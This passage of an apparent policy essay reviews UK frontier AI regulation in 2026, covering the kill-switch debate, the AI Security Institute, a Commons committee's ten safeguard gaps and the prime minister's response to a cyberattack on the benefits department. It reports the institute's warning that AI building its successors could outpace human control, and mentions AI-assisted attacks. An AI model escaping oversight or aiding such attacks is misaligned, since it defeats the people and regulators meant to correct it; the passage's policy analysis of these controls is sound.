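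Opponents of a kill switch raised better objections than the government did. Arab48 reported their argument that victims of some AI attacks had taken months to notice, by which time the intrusion was largely over, and that officials can't use a switch in an emergency they don't know about. A shutdown also hurts people who depend on the model, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June, when an American order cut off their access. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that critics also wanted British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

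Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it better to have such switches than not, but advised British politicians to focus on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would slow development meaningfully. That seems the right priority. Still, it is hard to see what the government lost by taking a power it might never need, particularly as it had asked in February 2024 how people would be able to interrupt AI agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

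The refusal made a change in the law less likely, but Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, took the idea to the Commons and won support from several parties. By then a UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill was also before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, which called it the latest in a succession of private members' bills to curb or control AI. Such bills, which ordinary members introduce without the government, rarely pass unless ministers help, because ministers control most of the Commons' time. In mid-November Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI safety.

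Ministers did use the cybersecurity bill for a smaller step. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that on 19 October they tabled their own amendment, intended to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Ministers could have sought this kind of information-gathering law in 2023.

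### Inspectors without powers

Narayan had more standing than his predecessors because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He explained his thinking more fully at Imperial College London on 12 October.

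In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. He began with the textile mills of the Industrial Revolution, where laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and said that widely available open models made it impossible for Britain to isolate itself.

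The best defence of the British record since 2023 is probably that the government put technical expertise ahead of legislation. A country that passes a law on frontier models without anyone who understands them may get only paperwork. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical experts, while the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect in August 2026. British officials had also been testing models for years before the EU could compel anyone to cooperate.

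But the history also counts against him. An Act of Parliament let the inspectors of 1833 enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas the institute's staff can't demand to see a model. The EU had such powers but, unlike Britain, few experts.

A testing body that depends on the labs' invitations also has some reason not to offend them. Concern about closeness to the labs extended beyond the institute. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what protected ARIA's commercially valuable information.

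### Ten gaps and a power to stop

The day after Narayan's speech, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Byrne's committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Byrne said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

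AI companies told a committee of MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also learned that each company used its own safety thresholds and decided for itself whether its models met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members include Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, published the first report from this inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The table pairs each gap with the committee's main remedy, based on the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls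 for an AI Safety and Security*.

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers decide, using the institute's technical evidence |
| No legal right of access to models | Developers of high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check of companies' safety claims | The regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
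| No required safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments that outsiders scrutinise |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Compulsory reports |
| No power to restrict or halt a system | The regulator can delay or forbid deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | International cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and ways for people to get a remedy |
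| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The government had acknowledged the second gap in the white paper's passage on foundation models. The institute had narrowed it in practice by testing the models of companies that cooperated, but the law had not changed. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", nor the disclosure of incidents, nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

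The seventh gap, which the committee headed "Power to stop", goes well beyond the kill switch that Clement-Jones wanted as a last resort for a model already out of control. The committee's regulator would be able to act earlier, first demanding proof, then pausing a training run or holding back a release. MPs insisted that safeguards apply while companies are developing a system, a stage the EU's Act does not cover. The UK, which has no law on frontier models, would therefore go from having fewer powers than the EU to having more.

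Such a regulator could pause any high-risk training that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, did in Britain. It could not stop a training run in California, but it could stop the finished model from going on sale in Britain, much as the European Commission can in the EU. Because Britain is a smaller market than the EU, a company facing strict British rules might release its model there last or not at all, which it would be more reluctant to do in the EU. The committee conceded that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

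The committee also drew attention to Chinese developers, who increasingly release open-weight models that anyone can download and no regulator can recall. Its remedies for irreversible release are the least developed of the ten. To address the general problem of reach, it recommended pursuing an international agreement and safeguards at home together. It said ministers should publish their objectives within three months and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to work towards a convention or treaty. It added that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home, which is a fair reply to the Cabinet Office's argument of 11 September.

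MPs also made an economic argument. Using estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, they calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but they thought people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. In 2023 ministers had treated regulation mainly as something that might slow adoption. The committee and the white paper both aimed for economic growth.

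### The attack on the benefits department

In late November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and pensions. Officials took some services offline as a precaution, but payments continued, and the attackers had apparently taken no personal data. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

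Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Attackers have automated their work for decades, and investigators had not found out who was responsible. A count of AI-assisted attacks also depends on victims recognising that AI was used, though a rise that steep in one month would be hard to explain by better reporting alone. If the attackers used a downloaded model, no duty on an American lab would have stopped them.

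Burnham took his larger warning from a letter by the directors of the AI Security Institute, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated the previous day. He read parts of it aloud, which LBC quotes in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating. They said they were "highly uncertain", but thought that if development continued as it was, AI could improve too quickly for people to keep it under control. Burnham called it a tipping point. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had.

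His proposals, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, have four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and he wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks.

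In September the Cabinet Office had stressed the responsibility of companies, but Burnham now said that elected governments must shape the future of AI. His call for international guardrails put him at odds with Donald Trump, who had dismissed the need for them. The US also spends less on its counterpart to the institute, about $10 million a year, or roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

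Companies' obligations changed much less. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he announced no bill to oblige them to accept it. He did not ask for a pause or a slowdown. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres. The bill puts duties on the likely victims of an attack, not on the developers of the models. Government services, including the DWP, were outside its scope, and ministers offered an amendment committing them only to review that exclusion.

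The Manchester summit is set for 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after the warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. For the summit to agree on international guardrails, Trump would have to drop his objection to them, or the other members would have to go ahead without the US, where most of the leading labs are. An agreement on testing standards may well be possible sooner, but if the institute's directors are right about the pace of development, several more generations of models will come out before the summit.

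### Did monitoring lead to action?

Under the white paper, the government would hold back, watch closely and intervene when the evidence justified it. This required someone to collect the evidence and someone to decide in advance what would count as enough.

The monitoring went partly to plan. By February 2024 ministers had recruited a team to monitor AI risks across the economy, and were preparing to consult on a risk register and on ways of measuring whether the scheme worked. But the institute, which the white paper did not mention, came to do the most important monitoring. Its directors wrote to Burnham on a Sunday, and he read their letter to MPs the next day. A regulator's annual report would probably not have had the same effect. Much of the other evidence that moved Parliament in 2026 came from outside the government's system, including OpenAI's account of its own accident, warnings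 from Anthropic staff and the attack on the DWP.

In 2023 the government promised proposals within a year on the "thresholds or triggers" for stepping in, but it never produced them. In November 2026 the committee put the missing risk thresholds first on its list of gaps. Without thresholds, ministers could respond to each new piece of evidence with more money, a new committee or an international initiative. These may be useful, but ministers could keep responding this way and never reach a point at which they had to legislate.

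In 2023 ministers gave uncertainty as their reason to wait. In 2026 a minister could still say accurately that understanding of the risk had not matured, since the institute's directors described themselves as highly uncertain about how far AI would go in building its own successors. But the directors thought the possibility serious enough to write to the prime minister.
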